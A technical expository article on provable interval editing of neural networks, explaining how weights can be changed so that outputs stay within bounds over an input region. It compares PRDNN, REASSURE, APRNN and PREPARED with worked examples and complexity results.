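# Provable interval editing of neural networks: choosing weights so that outputs stay within set bounds over an input region

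## The problem: weights that keep every output in a region within bounds

Provable interval editing means changing the weights of a trained neural network so that each output provably stays within given limits for every input in a given range. Tao and Thakur (2024) stated the problem under this name in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* and proposed PREPARED, a method that replaces it with a linear program.

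Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network's outputs stay within bounds over a whole region. It fits the weights to a finite set of examples and relies on generalisation for all other inputs. Testing checks more inputs, but it cannot check them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) discuss an aircraft collision-avoidance system that engineers had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and point out that even this many tests cannot rule out a fault in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

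### The network and its parameters

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. In the simplest design two kinds of layer alternate. An affine layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, giving Wx + b. A ReLU layer then applies max(x, 0) to each number separately: a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. Each position in a layer is a unit, and a ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Most networks end with an affine layer, so that the outputs can be negative. A network with two affine layers and one ReLU layer between them is therefore the function

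N(x; θ) = W₂ · max(W₁x + b₁, 0) + b₂.

The symbol θ stands for the parameters, which are all the entries of the W's and b's. An edit changes their values but not the number, kind or size of the layers. Networks in the latest edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers (programs that try to prove properties of networks), range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

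A toy network from Katz and colleagues, used again below, has one input x, two ReLU units and one output. The first unit computes max(x, 0), the second computes max(−x, 0), and the output is the first minus the second, which always equals x. Changing the second unit's output weight from −1 to 1 makes the output the sum of the two units, which is |x|. This leaves the output unchanged for positive inputs but gives it the wrong sign for every negative input.

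### The editing problem

Write l and u for the lists of lower and upper limits on the inputs, and L and U for the lower and upper limits on the outputs. The inputs between l and u form a box: an interval if there is one input, a rectangle if there are two, and so on. With θ for the old parameters and θ′ for the new ones, the provable interval editing problem is to

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖
subject to L ≤ N(x; θ′) ≤ U for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u.

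The goal is to change the trained weights and biases as little as possible so that every input in the box gives outputs within the target bounds. The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the total size of the change, such as the sum of the absolute changes to the individual parameters. The definition does not specify which norm to use.

Without the first line, which minimizes ‖θ′ − θ‖, the problem would be trivial. Setting every last-layer weight to zero and each last-layer bias to the midpoint of its target bounds would satisfy the constraint, but the network would then return the same output for every input and lose everything it had learned. The first line is there to prevent this, though it is only a proxy for what the user presumably wants, which is for the network's behaviour elsewhere to change little. A small change to the weights can still change that behaviour a lot, as in the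 toy network, where altering one weight spoiled the outputs for half of all inputs.

The problem is difficult because the constraint must hold for every input in the region. Correcting a network on fifty chosen images imposes only fifty conditions, but a box in which even one coordinate can vary contains infinitely many inputs, and testing a finite sample of them cannot prove that the constraint holds.

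Tao and Thakur also define a more general version, in which the input region and the set of allowed outputs are polytopes, regions described by finitely many linear inequalities. A box is a polytope with two inequalities per coordinate. The general form also allows inequalities that relate coordinates to each other, such as y₁ ≤ y₂. Separate bounds on each output cannot express this directly, but one can often get around this by appending a fixed affine layer that computes y₂ − y₁ and requiring that new output to be at least 0.

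### Three properties written as inequalities

A property consists of an input region and the outputs allowed on it. The three properties below come from image recognition, aviation and physics, and some fit the interval form better than others.

Local robustness is the property that a classifier keeps giving the correct label when its input changes slightly. Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The input region is the box

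xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε for every pixel i,

and if the correct label is k, the condition on the outputs is yⱼ < yₖ for every other label j. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the box takes 6,144 inequalities and the output condition takes nine. Tao and Thakur used ε = 0.5/255 on these images, half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Definitions differ slightly here. Katz and colleagues ask only that the label stay the same throughout the box, which a network could satisfy by being wrong about all of it.

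The second property concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the lowest score wins. One of the rules that Katz and colleagues wrote down covers an intruder that is far away and much slower:

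distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second, intruder's speed ≤ 60 feet per second
⟹ score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500.

The inputs' natural ranges supply the missing limits (for example, the angles lie between −π and π), so this is a box of inputs with a bound on one output, which is the interval form.

Other ACAS Xu rules fit interval bounds less well. When an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice should be "strong right", so its score must be lower than each of the other four. These four inequalities define a polytope of allowed outputs. When an intruder is straight ahead and closing, "clear of conflict" must *not* have the lowest score. This holds if any one of the other four scores is lower, so the inequalities are joined by "or" and the allowed outputs no longer form a single polytope. Tao and Thakur handle such rules with mixed-integer programming,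 which requires some unknowns to be whole numbers and has no polynomial-time guarantee.

Conservation of mass is the physical example. Tao and Thakur trained a network to model a plume rising through the Earth's mantle, with a horizontal velocity u and a vertical velocity v at each point of a 31 × 31 grid. Because the flow is incompressible, as much material must leave any small region as enters it, which physicists write as ∇·(u, v) = 0. On a grid with equal spacing, one common approximation of this law is

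u(i+1, j) − u(i−1, j) + v(i, j+1) − v(i, j−1) = 0 at each interior point (i, j).

The equation is linear in the velocities, and as an equality it can be written as two inequalities, ≤ 0 and ≥ 0. A second law is that nothing flows through the boundary. At a vertical wall, this means u must be 0, so its lower and upper target bounds are both 0. The input region was the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex region containing them all. This region is a polytope, but generally not a box.

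Some physical laws are harder to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark on electric power grids that includes a similar balance, in which the net power at each node equals the sum of the flows in the lines attached to it. Checking this balance involves sines, cosines and squares, so the benchmark's designers added a second component to the network that calculates the violation. The verifier then checks that the violation stays within a tolerance.

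### Verification and editing

Verification is the older and better-developed task. The weights are known, and the task is to determine whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. In VNN-COMP, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier must report either that the property holds or that it fails, and in the second case it must supply a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer of either kind earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, with 186 instances.

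A verifier finds faults and does nothing about them. Katz and colleagues proved the rule about distant, slow intruders for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on the other four. On a different rule, which allowed one network only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in certain situations, they found a counterexample, and the remedy they named was retraining. Retraining may well help, but it comes with no assurance that the new network obeys the rule, or that it still obeys the others. (Nor is every violation worth repairing. A further rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tried, and they later judged the behaviour acceptable.)

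In editing, the weights are unknown as well, and the task is to find a single θ′ that works for every x. Even in the first layer, a term such as 3x, which is linear for a verifier, becomes wx, a product of two unknowns. The bounding techniques inside verifiers mostly treat the weights as constants, which is why, Tao and Thakur argue, they do not carry over to editing.

### Bounds, linear programs, soundness and completeness

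Interval bound propagation is the simplest of those bounding techniques. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in a layer from the limits of the layer before. For example, a unit might compute 2a − 3b + 1, where a and b each lie in [0, 1]. Because a has a positive weight and b has a negative one, the unit's value is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 2·1 − 3·0 + 1 = 3. It is smallest when a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 2·0 − 3·1 + 1 = −2. The unit's value therefore lies in [−2, 3]. If a ReLU follows, applying max(x, 0) to both ends changes the range to [0, 3]. The method then uses these limits to compute those of the next layer.

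Interval bounds are exact for the first affine layer because the coordinates of a box vary independently, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The inputs to deeper layers depend on one another, so the bounds there can be loose. For example, when x ranges over [−1, 1] in the toy network that computes |x|, each of the two ReLU units lies in [0, 1], so interval bound propagation puts their sum in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1] because the two units are never active together, but the method keeps only each unit's own limits. The gap can be considerable in slightly larger networks. In a worked example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval propagation gives [−56, 32] for an output whose true range is [−33.0, 18.89]. Gowal, Dvijotham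 and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but they found that suitable training can produce a network for which the bounds are tight. The looseness therefore depends on the weights as well as on the method.

A linear program is the problem of finding values that minimise a linear function while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. Solvers can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, suppose the output of the unit above must lie in [−3, 2.5] and only its bias t, now 1, may change. The output range is [t − 3, t + 2], so the constraints are t − 3 ≥ −3 and t + 2 ≤ 2.5, and t must lie between 0 and 0.5. The function to minimise is the decrease in the bias, 1 −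 t, so the solution is t = 0.5. Every output now lies in [−2.5, 2.5].

A method is sound if every positive answer it gives is correct, and complete if it finds a positive answer whenever one exists. Interval bound propagation is a sound but incomplete verification method. It never certifies a false claim, because the interval it computes always contains the true range. But it can fail to prove a true one. For example, the |x| network never exceeds 1.5 on [−1, 1], but interval bound propagation can't prove this because the upper bound it computes is 2.

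Verifiers can regain completeness by doing more computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes branch-and-bound as the approach of the best current verifiers. It splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If [−1, 1] is split at zero, then in each half one of the two ReLU units is off throughout, so the upper limit drops to 1 in both halves and the proof succeeds. However, the number of cases may grow very large, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, resolving only some queries.

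An editing method is sound if it returns only weights that satisfy the property, and complete if it returns such weights whenever any exist. Loose bounds don't make a method unsound, but they rule out some weights that would have worked. A method that relies on them may therefore change the weights more than necessary or fail to find an edit when one exists.

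## Why the exact problem is hard, and how earlier methods made it linear

A linear program cannot express the editing problem directly, because it allows only finitely many constraints, all linear in the unknowns. The box contains infinitely many inputs, and a network's output is not linear in its weights.

### Products and switches

A network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output computes v · max(wx + b, 0) + c. If both biases are 0 and w is positive, requiring the output at x = 1 to be at most 1 means that vw ≤ 1. The pairs w = 4, v = ¼ and w = ¼, v = 4 both satisfy this condition, but the pair halfway between them, w = v = 2.125, does not, because its product is about 4.5. No set of linear inequalities can describe the condition exactly, because the halfway point between two solutions of such a set is always a solution too. Each further layer adds another factor to the product.

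The products disappear if the weights of only one layer may change. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out that the biases of all later layers can also change, because only known weights multiply them.

The ReLU units remain a problem even then. A unit's weight determines both how steeply its output rises and where it switches on. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this coupling and illustrate it with a small network that, for inputs between 0 and 2, computes

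−max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0).

The output is −x up to x = 1 and −1 after that. Doubling the weight in the second term, max(x − 1, 0), gives max(2x − 1, 0). This changes the slope after the bend from 0 to 1 and moves the bend from x = 1 to x = 0.5. An input of 0.7 now lies after the bend instead of before it, so a different formula gives its output. A solver that searches over weights has to allow for every such switch, and n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations.

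### The complexity of repair

Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) classified a close relative of the editing problem. The task is to decide whether one can change at most k parameters, within permitted ranges, so that every input in one polytope gives an output in another. This limits how many parameters change, whereas interval editing minimises the total size of the change.

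Verification, which checks whether a network with fixed weights keeps its outputs within the bounds, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means roughly that a "no" answer always has a short proof (a counterexample), but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the answer. Repair must also choose the weights, and its complexity class depends on which weights are allowed.

If the new weights must come from a finite grid of values, repair lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ). This class contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here x is the edit and y is the input. Once an edit is chosen from the grid, its weights are known constants, so checking it is ordinary verification.

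If the weights can take any real value in their ranges, repair lies in a class written ∃∀ℝ. The question has the same form, but the choice and the reply now consist of real numbers, and the condition is a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The polynomials come from the products of unknown weights. (Rounding the weights after a continuous search therefore mixes two different problems, as Wurm notes.)

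Both results are upper limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is complete for each class, meaning as hard as any problem in it. A weaker lower limit comes from the case k = 0, where no parameter may change and repair becomes verification, so repair is at least as hard as verification.

A related theorem suggests that the products alone cause much of the difficulty. Wurm considers networks with no ReLU units, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed. If the weights may vary within narrow tolerances, deciding whether some weights and some input reach a given set of outputs is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The proof uses parameters that appear in two places, as in convolutional networks, and Wurm leaves open whether the result holds without such sharing.

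These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out a method that considers only edits satisfying a set of linear constraints. The methods from 2021 onwards work this way.

### Exact solvers

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Ben Goldberger, Guy Katz and two co-authors applied exact constraint solving to network repair. Their method uses a verifier to search for the smallest change to one layer that corrects the network's outputs on a given list of inputs. It keeps the architecture, and its guarantee covers only the listed inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on an ACAS Xu network it had repaired only three points after running for a few days.

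Even these smallest changes could greatly reduce a network's accuracy on other inputs. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, examined networks that Goldberger's group had repaired to remove a watermark, a set of images with planted labels that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. Accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits was 96.8% before repair, 87.5% after the repair of one watermark image, 57.1% after five, and 6.7% after 25, which is worse than random guessing.

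In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) reduced the repair of a two-dimensional region to conditions at finitely many points, but solving the resulting problem exactly with the general-purpose solver Z3 was also too slow. Instead, they repeatedly applied an exact method for changing one weight at a time. The next method kept their reduction to finitely many points.

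### PRDNN: separate the switches from the values

PRDNN, the method in Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 paper, removes the coupling by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output. Each of its units passes its input through if the matching unit in the activation channel is on, and outputs 0 otherwise. The copies start out identical, so together they compute the same function as the original network.

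The repair then changes one layer of the value channel. This does not affect the switches, because they depend only on the activation channel, and for any fixed input the output is a linear function of the changes.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, polytopes within which the activation pattern is constant and the network is therefore affine. These regions cut the requested input region into pieces. An affine function on a polytope takes its extreme values at the corners, so if the outputs at all the corners of a piece are within bounds, so is every other output from that piece. Checking the corners of every piece therefore covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the requested region. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points.

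Their example uses the small network above and requires outputs between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. The network violates this for every x above 0.8. The bend at x = 1 divides the interval into two pieces, so the key points are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 appears twice because it is an end of both pieces, and the formulas for the two pieces may give different outputs there after the repair.

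Let d₁ be the change to the weight in the first term, and d₂ and d₃ the changes to the weight and bias in the second. The constraints are

−0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5d₁ ≤ −0.4 (at 0.5)
−0.8 ≤ −1 − d₁ ≤ −0.4 (at 1, from the left)
−0.8 ≤ −1 − d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≤ −0.4 (at 1, from the right)
−0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5d₁ + 1.5d₂ + d₃ ≤ −0.4 (at 1.5).

The upper bound at 0.5 requires d₁ ≥ −0.2, and the lower bound at 1 requires d₁ ≤ −0.2, so d₁ must be −0.2. The other two changes can be zero. (The paper prints the third line without d₂ and d₃, which doesn't change the answer.) The repaired output is −0.8x up to x = 1 and 0.2x − 1 after it. It falls from −0.4 to −0.8 and then rises to −0.7, so it stays within the bounds.

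The second channel was not needed in this case, because the unit that computes max(x, 0) switches on at 0 whether its weight is 1 or 0.8. The same change in the ordinary network gives the same result. Another of their examples shows why the channel is needed in general. The output must be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest repair is d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ ≈ 1.133. In the ordinary network, these changes would make the second unit switch on at about x = 0.47, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73, outside the bounds. With two channels, the unit stays off until x = 1, and the output at 0.5 is exactly −0.8.

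This repaired network is discontinuous at x = 1, where its output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. Fu and Li object to PRDNN partly because it can make a continuous network discontinuous. The repaired network also needs a second set of weights, so it is not an edit of the original network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that PRDNN either returns the smallest change to the chosen layer of the value channel or shows that no change to that layer would work. Its running time is polynomial in the number of key points, but that number can be very large. For a network with m units and an n-dimensional region, they expect the number of linear regions to grow like mⁿ. Their tool for listing the regions handled only one or two dimensions, so for a five-input ACAS Xu network they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space, which took 21 seconds. They could repair only the last layer this way,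 because the linear program had no solution for any of the others.

### REASSURE: add a patch to each faulty region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged. It adds a small patch network for each linear region that contains a violation. The patch's output corrects the original output inside that region and fades to zero just outside it.

Their example network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and computes

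max(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, 0) + max(2x₁ − x₂, 0).

The output should lie in [0, 2]. The only faulty linear region is the one where both units are on. Its corners are (0.2, 0.4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The output there is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1).

The method looks for an affine correction p(x) that brings every output in the region within bounds and whose largest absolute value is as small as possible. One solution is p = −½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), which makes the corrected output 2.5x₁ − 0.5. This ranges from 0 to 2 over the region. The correction is never larger than 1 in size, and no smaller one would do, because the output at (1, 1) must fall from 3 to 2. (Fu and Li print a different correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂. It also lowers the maximum to 2, but it takes the output at (0.2, 0.4) down to −0.3, below the lower bound. Their linear program would reject it, so the slip affects the illustration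 and not the method.)

A support network g then confines the correction to the region. It outputs 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside. With K at least as large as the correction ever gets, the patch is

max(p + Kg − K, 0) − max(−p + Kg − K, 0).

This equals p where g = 1 and zero where g = 0. The repaired function stays continuous, and if the support network's output falls steeply enough, linear regions that do not touch the faulty one keep exactly their old outputs. An ordinary edit does not guarantee this. In this example, halving the first unit's output weight would keep the output within [0, 2] over the whole square, but it would also change outputs where nothing was wrong.

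REASSURE can also avoid listing the corners of a region. An affine function stays within a bound on a polytope exactly when the bound follows from multiplying the polytope's inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up. For instance, multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2.5 and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives 2.5x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 2. The linear program treats these multipliers as additional unknowns, so it needs only the region's inequalities.

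REASSURE still needs a patch for every faulty linear region. Fu and Li repaired all 87 faulty regions in a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, in about 2.5 seconds. After they removed redundant inequalities, each patch added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000. The overhead is much greater in larger networks. Tao and colleagues calculate that each patch would add 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. When they used REASSURE to repair 500 regions of another digit classifier, it grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to process one image. A polytope in a high-dimensional input space can contain far more than 500 linear regions, and REASSURE cannot list the faulty ones.

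Tao and colleagues also dispute the soundness that Fu and Li claim in their title. They describe three failures:

- Two points in the same linear region may have conflicting requirements. REASSURE then returns an incorrect network, although it should report that it cannot make the repair.
- A faulty linear region may overlap two input polytopes with different requirements. REASSURE adds a patch for each, and the sum can satisfy neither.
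- Two neighbouring regions may have different requirements. Their support networks interfere at the shared boundary, where the output may violate both.

The objection about points applies directly to Fu and Li's definition of point repair, which gives each faulty input its own correct output. Suppose the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5 lie in one linear region and need outputs of at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. An affine patch cannot meet all three bounds because it leaves the network affine on that region, and a line that satisfies the first two bounds is at least 0.6 at the third input. The two objections about polytopes are narrower. Fu and Li state their soundness theorem for a single polytope of allowed outputs, and they give a rule for combining patches on adjoining regions under that one requirement. Their paper predates the criticism.

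### APRNN: keep the architecture and fix the switches

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, edits a network by changing only its existing weights and biases. It takes each input region as a list of corners and makes the network affine on that region, so correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs everywhere inside.

Correcting only the corners of the input region would not be enough. In one example, the output must lie in [0, 0.4] for every x in [1.5, 3]. Repairing the two endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at x = 2 is 0.532. The output rises until x = 2, where a ReLU unit switches on and makes it fall, so the peak is inside the interval.

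APRNN prevents this by adding constraints on the switches. It picks a reference point for the region and records which ReLU units are on there. It then requires every unit to be in the same state at every corner. For a first-layer unit that should be off, the constraints in the example are

1.5w + b < 0 and 3w + b < 0,

which are linear in the unknown weight w and bias b. If the unit's input is negative at both ends, it is negative everywhere between them. The same argument, applied layer by layer, fixes the activation pattern of the entire region.

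The method can solve several linear programs in turn. Each treats the weights of only one layer as variables, so no two variables are multiplied together. In the example, the first program changes the troublesome unit from max(x − 2, 0) to max(0.75x − 2.25, 0), which stays at zero until x = 3. The second adjusts the output layer, and the final output then rises linearly from 0.1 at x = 1.5 to 0.4 at x = 3.

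This approach rules out valid edits in which the network bends inside the region but stays within bounds. Dividing the region into smaller pieces helps, since the network then has to be affine only on each piece. Tao and colleagues did this for an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters. They cut the input regions of five safety properties into 27,600 simplices (the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles), and in 102 seconds APRNN found an edit that satisfies all five properties over their entire valid input regions. The choice of reference points also matters. APRNN fails on the three conflicting points above if it keeps them all in one linear region, but it succeeds with reference points that separate them.

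### The number of corners

APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, which can be small even when the network has many inputs. Tao and colleagues repaired a digit classifier on five regions, each made up of all the blends of seven rotated copies of an image. Each region has only seven corners, although the images have 784 pixels. The repair took 59 seconds.

Boxes are much less favourable because a box in which d coordinates vary has 2ᵈ corners, one for each combination of lower and upper limits. The five-dimensional boxes of ACAS Xu have 32. Tao and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 200 ReLU units, increasing the number of pixels that could vary. At 16 pixels, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds (about three hours and 40 minutes). With one condition per unit at each corner, that is about 13 million constraints on the units' on/off states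 alone.

Each additional pixel that may vary doubles the number of corners of the input box. If all 784 pixels of a digit image may vary, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. For a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the number of corners has 925 digits. Yet 6,144 inequalities, two per pixel value, describe the same box. Tao and colleagues named repairing networks over regions described by inequalities as a challenge for future work, and PREPARED addresses it by computing with the lower and upper limits of the box instead of its corners.

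## Turning output bounds into linear constraints on the weights

PREPARED calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer, as interval bound propagation does. Because some weights and biases are still unknown, most of the limits are unknown too, and each step becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities relating these unknowns. Tao and Thakur call the complete set a parametric linear relaxation. If a choice of parameters and limits satisfies it, the network with those parameters has outputs within those limits for every input in the box.

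A unit's upper limit only has to be at least as large as the unit's largest value. Linear inequalities can often express such a limit even when they cannot express the largest value itself.

### One input and one unknown weight

Suppose an input x can be anything between −1 and 2, and its weight w is unknown. For any given w, the product xw is greatest at one end of the interval, so its largest value is 2w if w is positive and −w if w is negative. No single linear formula covers both cases. But a number p is a valid upper limit exactly when it is at least as large as both expressions:

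p ≥ −w and p ≥ 2w.

If w = 1, the smallest p allowed is 2, and if w = −3, it is 3. Both are the true maximum. A lower limit q must likewise satisfy q ≤ −w and q ≤ 2w, so the largest q allowed is −1 for w = 1 and −6 for w = −3. For an input between l and u, the four conditions are

p ≥ lw, p ≥ uw, q ≤ lw and q ≤ uw.

They are linear in the unknowns w, p and q because l and u are known numbers.

These conditions introduce no approximation. On a graph of p against w, the lines p = −w and p = 2w form a V, and the valid points are those on or above it. This region, called the epigraph, is convex, so linear inequalities can describe it exactly. A solver may pick a larger p than necessary, but that only widens the interval, which never makes the target bounds easier to meet.

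A cruder approach would treat the weight as a second input with a known range. In most of their experiments, Tao and Thakur let each parameter change by at most 10, so a weight that is now 1 could end up anywhere between −9 and 11, and its product with an x in [−1, 2] anywhere in [−18, 22]. These limits would have to cover every possible edit, so no choice of w could tighten them. With p and q as unknowns, the limits depend on w, and at w = 1 they are −1 and 2.

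### The first edited layer

An affine layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights. Each weight wⱼᵢ, from input i to output j, gets its own pair of unknowns pⱼᵢ and qⱼᵢ, with the four inequalities above. The limits on output j are then

highⱼ = bⱼ + the sum of pⱼᵢ over all inputs i,
lowⱼ = bⱼ + the sum of qⱼᵢ over all inputs i.

The bias bⱼ is also unknown, but it is only added, so the equations stay linear. These limits are exact for each output, as are ordinary interval bounds on a first affine layer.

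Each weight adds four inequalities and each output adds two equations, for a total of 2n + 4mn constraints. A layer that connects the 784 pixels of a digit image to 100 units has 313,800 constraints on 235,500 unknowns. This is a large linear program, but its size grows in proportion to the number of weights, not the number of corners of the box.

### Which parameters can change

The input bounds of the next affine layer are unknowns, because they depend on the new weights of the previous layer. If the next layer's weights could also change, the condition p ≥ uw would contain a product of two unknowns and would no longer be linear. Tao and Thakur therefore fix the weights of every later affine layer, for example at their original values, and let only the biases change.

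With constant weights, the sign of each weight is known in advance, so it is also known which limit to use. Take a later unit that computes 2a − 3b + t, where t is its unknown bias. Its limits are

high = 2 · (upper limit of a) − 3 · (lower limit of b) + t,
low = 2 · (lower limit of a) − 3 · (upper limit of b) + t.

This is ordinary interval bound propagation, except that the limits and the bias are unknowns. A layer of this kind adds only 2n constraints, however many inputs it has.

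Editing can begin at a later layer if the user leaves the earlier layers unchanged and uses a verifier's bounding tool, such as DeepPoly or auto_LiRPA, to compute constant bounds on the values entering the first edited layer. Only the edited layers then add to the size of the linear program. The same approach handles an input region that is a polytope but not a box, because the tool encloses the values reaching the edited layers in a box.

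The unchanged layers can be of types that have no editing rule. Tao and Thakur edited BERT, a language model built from attention layers, without a rule for attention. They used DeepT, a bounding tool for such models, on the unchanged layers, and their final edits altered only the last layer. This works only if the bounding tool can handle the network. Tao and Thakur left out one VNN-COMP benchmark, based on the image classifier VGG16, because auto_LiRPA ran out of memory while calculating the intermediate limits.

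Starting at an earlier layer makes some new edits possible but rules out others, so it is worth trying several starting layers. An edit that starts at the last layer can change all of that layer's weights, while one that starts three layers before the end can change the weights of that earlier layer but not those of the last. For the CIFAR10 classifier and a larger one for the image collection TinyImageNet, Tao and Thakur allowed starting points as early as the fifth layer from the end, and the edits they reported changed only the last layer. For the mantle-flow network, the reported edit covered the last three layers.

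In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur free the same parameters, the weights of the first edited layer and the biases of all edited layers, to constrain a network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its input, at a list of individual inputs. Like APRNN, their method requires every ReLU unit to stay in a chosen on or off state at each listed input. With these states fixed, it needs no further approximation. PREPARED allows a unit to be on for some inputs in the box and off for others, so its rule for ReLU has to be valid in both states.

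### The rule for ReLU

If a ReLU unit's input lies between l and u, its largest output is max(u, 0) and its smallest is max(l, 0).

The upper limit works in the same way as the product did. To be at least max(u, 0), it must be at least as large as both terms:

high ≥ u and high ≥ 0.

This is exact, and it holds whatever u turns out to be.

The lower limit, by contrast, must be no greater than max(l, 0), which means low ≤ l *or* low ≤ 0. Linear constraints can't express this "or". For example, a lower limit of 0 is correct when l = −2, and a lower limit of 2 is correct when l = 2. Linear constraints that allow both cases also allow the point halfway between them, where l = 0 and the lower limit is 1. That limit is wrong because the output can be 0. As with the product of two unknown weights, linear inequalities therefore can't describe the condition exactly.

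Tao and Thakur use the equation

low = c · l

instead, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. This is always sound. If l is positive, c · l is no greater than l, and if l is negative, c · l is no greater than 0. The table shows how much it can lose.

| Lower limit of the input | True lower limit of the output | With c = 0 | With c = ½ | With c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
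| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Setting c = 0 is exact when l ≤ 0, which holds for any unit that is off for at least one input in the box. Setting c = 1 is exact when l ≥ 0, so it suits a unit that is on throughout the box. A value between 0 and 1 is exact only when l = 0.

An error in a lower limit can also affect upper limits in later layers. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit lies in [−4, 2] and the next layer computes 3 minus the unit's output. The unit's output lies in [0, 2], so the result lies in [1, 3]. With c = 1, the lower limit of the unit's output becomes −4, which no ReLU unit can produce, and the upper limit of the result rises to 7. Choosing c = 0 for a unit that is always on also makes the lower limit too low. If the unit's output lies in [5, 6] and the next layer subtracts 4.5, the result lies in [0.5, 1.5], but c = 0 gives [−4.5, 1.5].

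### Choosing c

The constant c must be fixed before the program is solved, because l is unknown and c · l would otherwise be a product of two unknowns. Each unit can have its own constant. Tao and Thakur require only that the constants lie between 0 and 1. They give no rule for choosing the constants and do not list the values used in their experiments, and they could not release their code because of intellectual-property restrictions. This omission matters because two implementations with different constants can return different edits, or one can find an edit where the other finds none.

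An obvious rule would be to calculate the original network's bounds and set c = 1 for units whose input has a positive lower bound and c = 0 for all others. If the edit is small, most units' inputs will probably stay on the same side of zero. A wrong choice of c makes the bounds looser, but they remain valid.

Intermediate values of c never do better than the best combination of zeros and ones. Given any edit found with intermediate values, we can replace each unit's c with 1 if the lower limit of the unit's input is positive under that edit, and with 0 otherwise. Every interval stays the same or becomes narrower, so the edit still satisfies the program. But this choice depends on the edit, which is unknown at the start, and n units have 2ⁿ combinations to try. A mixed-integer program could include the choice as one yes-or-no variable per unit, but solving it would no longer be guaranteed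 to take polynomial time.

None of this affects an edit that changes only a final affine layer, because no ReLU unit follows that layer. The edits of the two image classifiers changed only the final layer, so they did not depend on c.

### Tanh, sigmoid and ELU

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped activation function that rises from −1 to 1. Its graph curves upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, so neither the region above it nor the region below it is convex. Tao and Thakur place two conditions on the upper limit. They draw a line that touches the curve at zero or somewhere to the right of zero, and find where the line crosses the curve on the left. The upper limit must be at least as high as the line, and at least as high as the curve at the crossing point.

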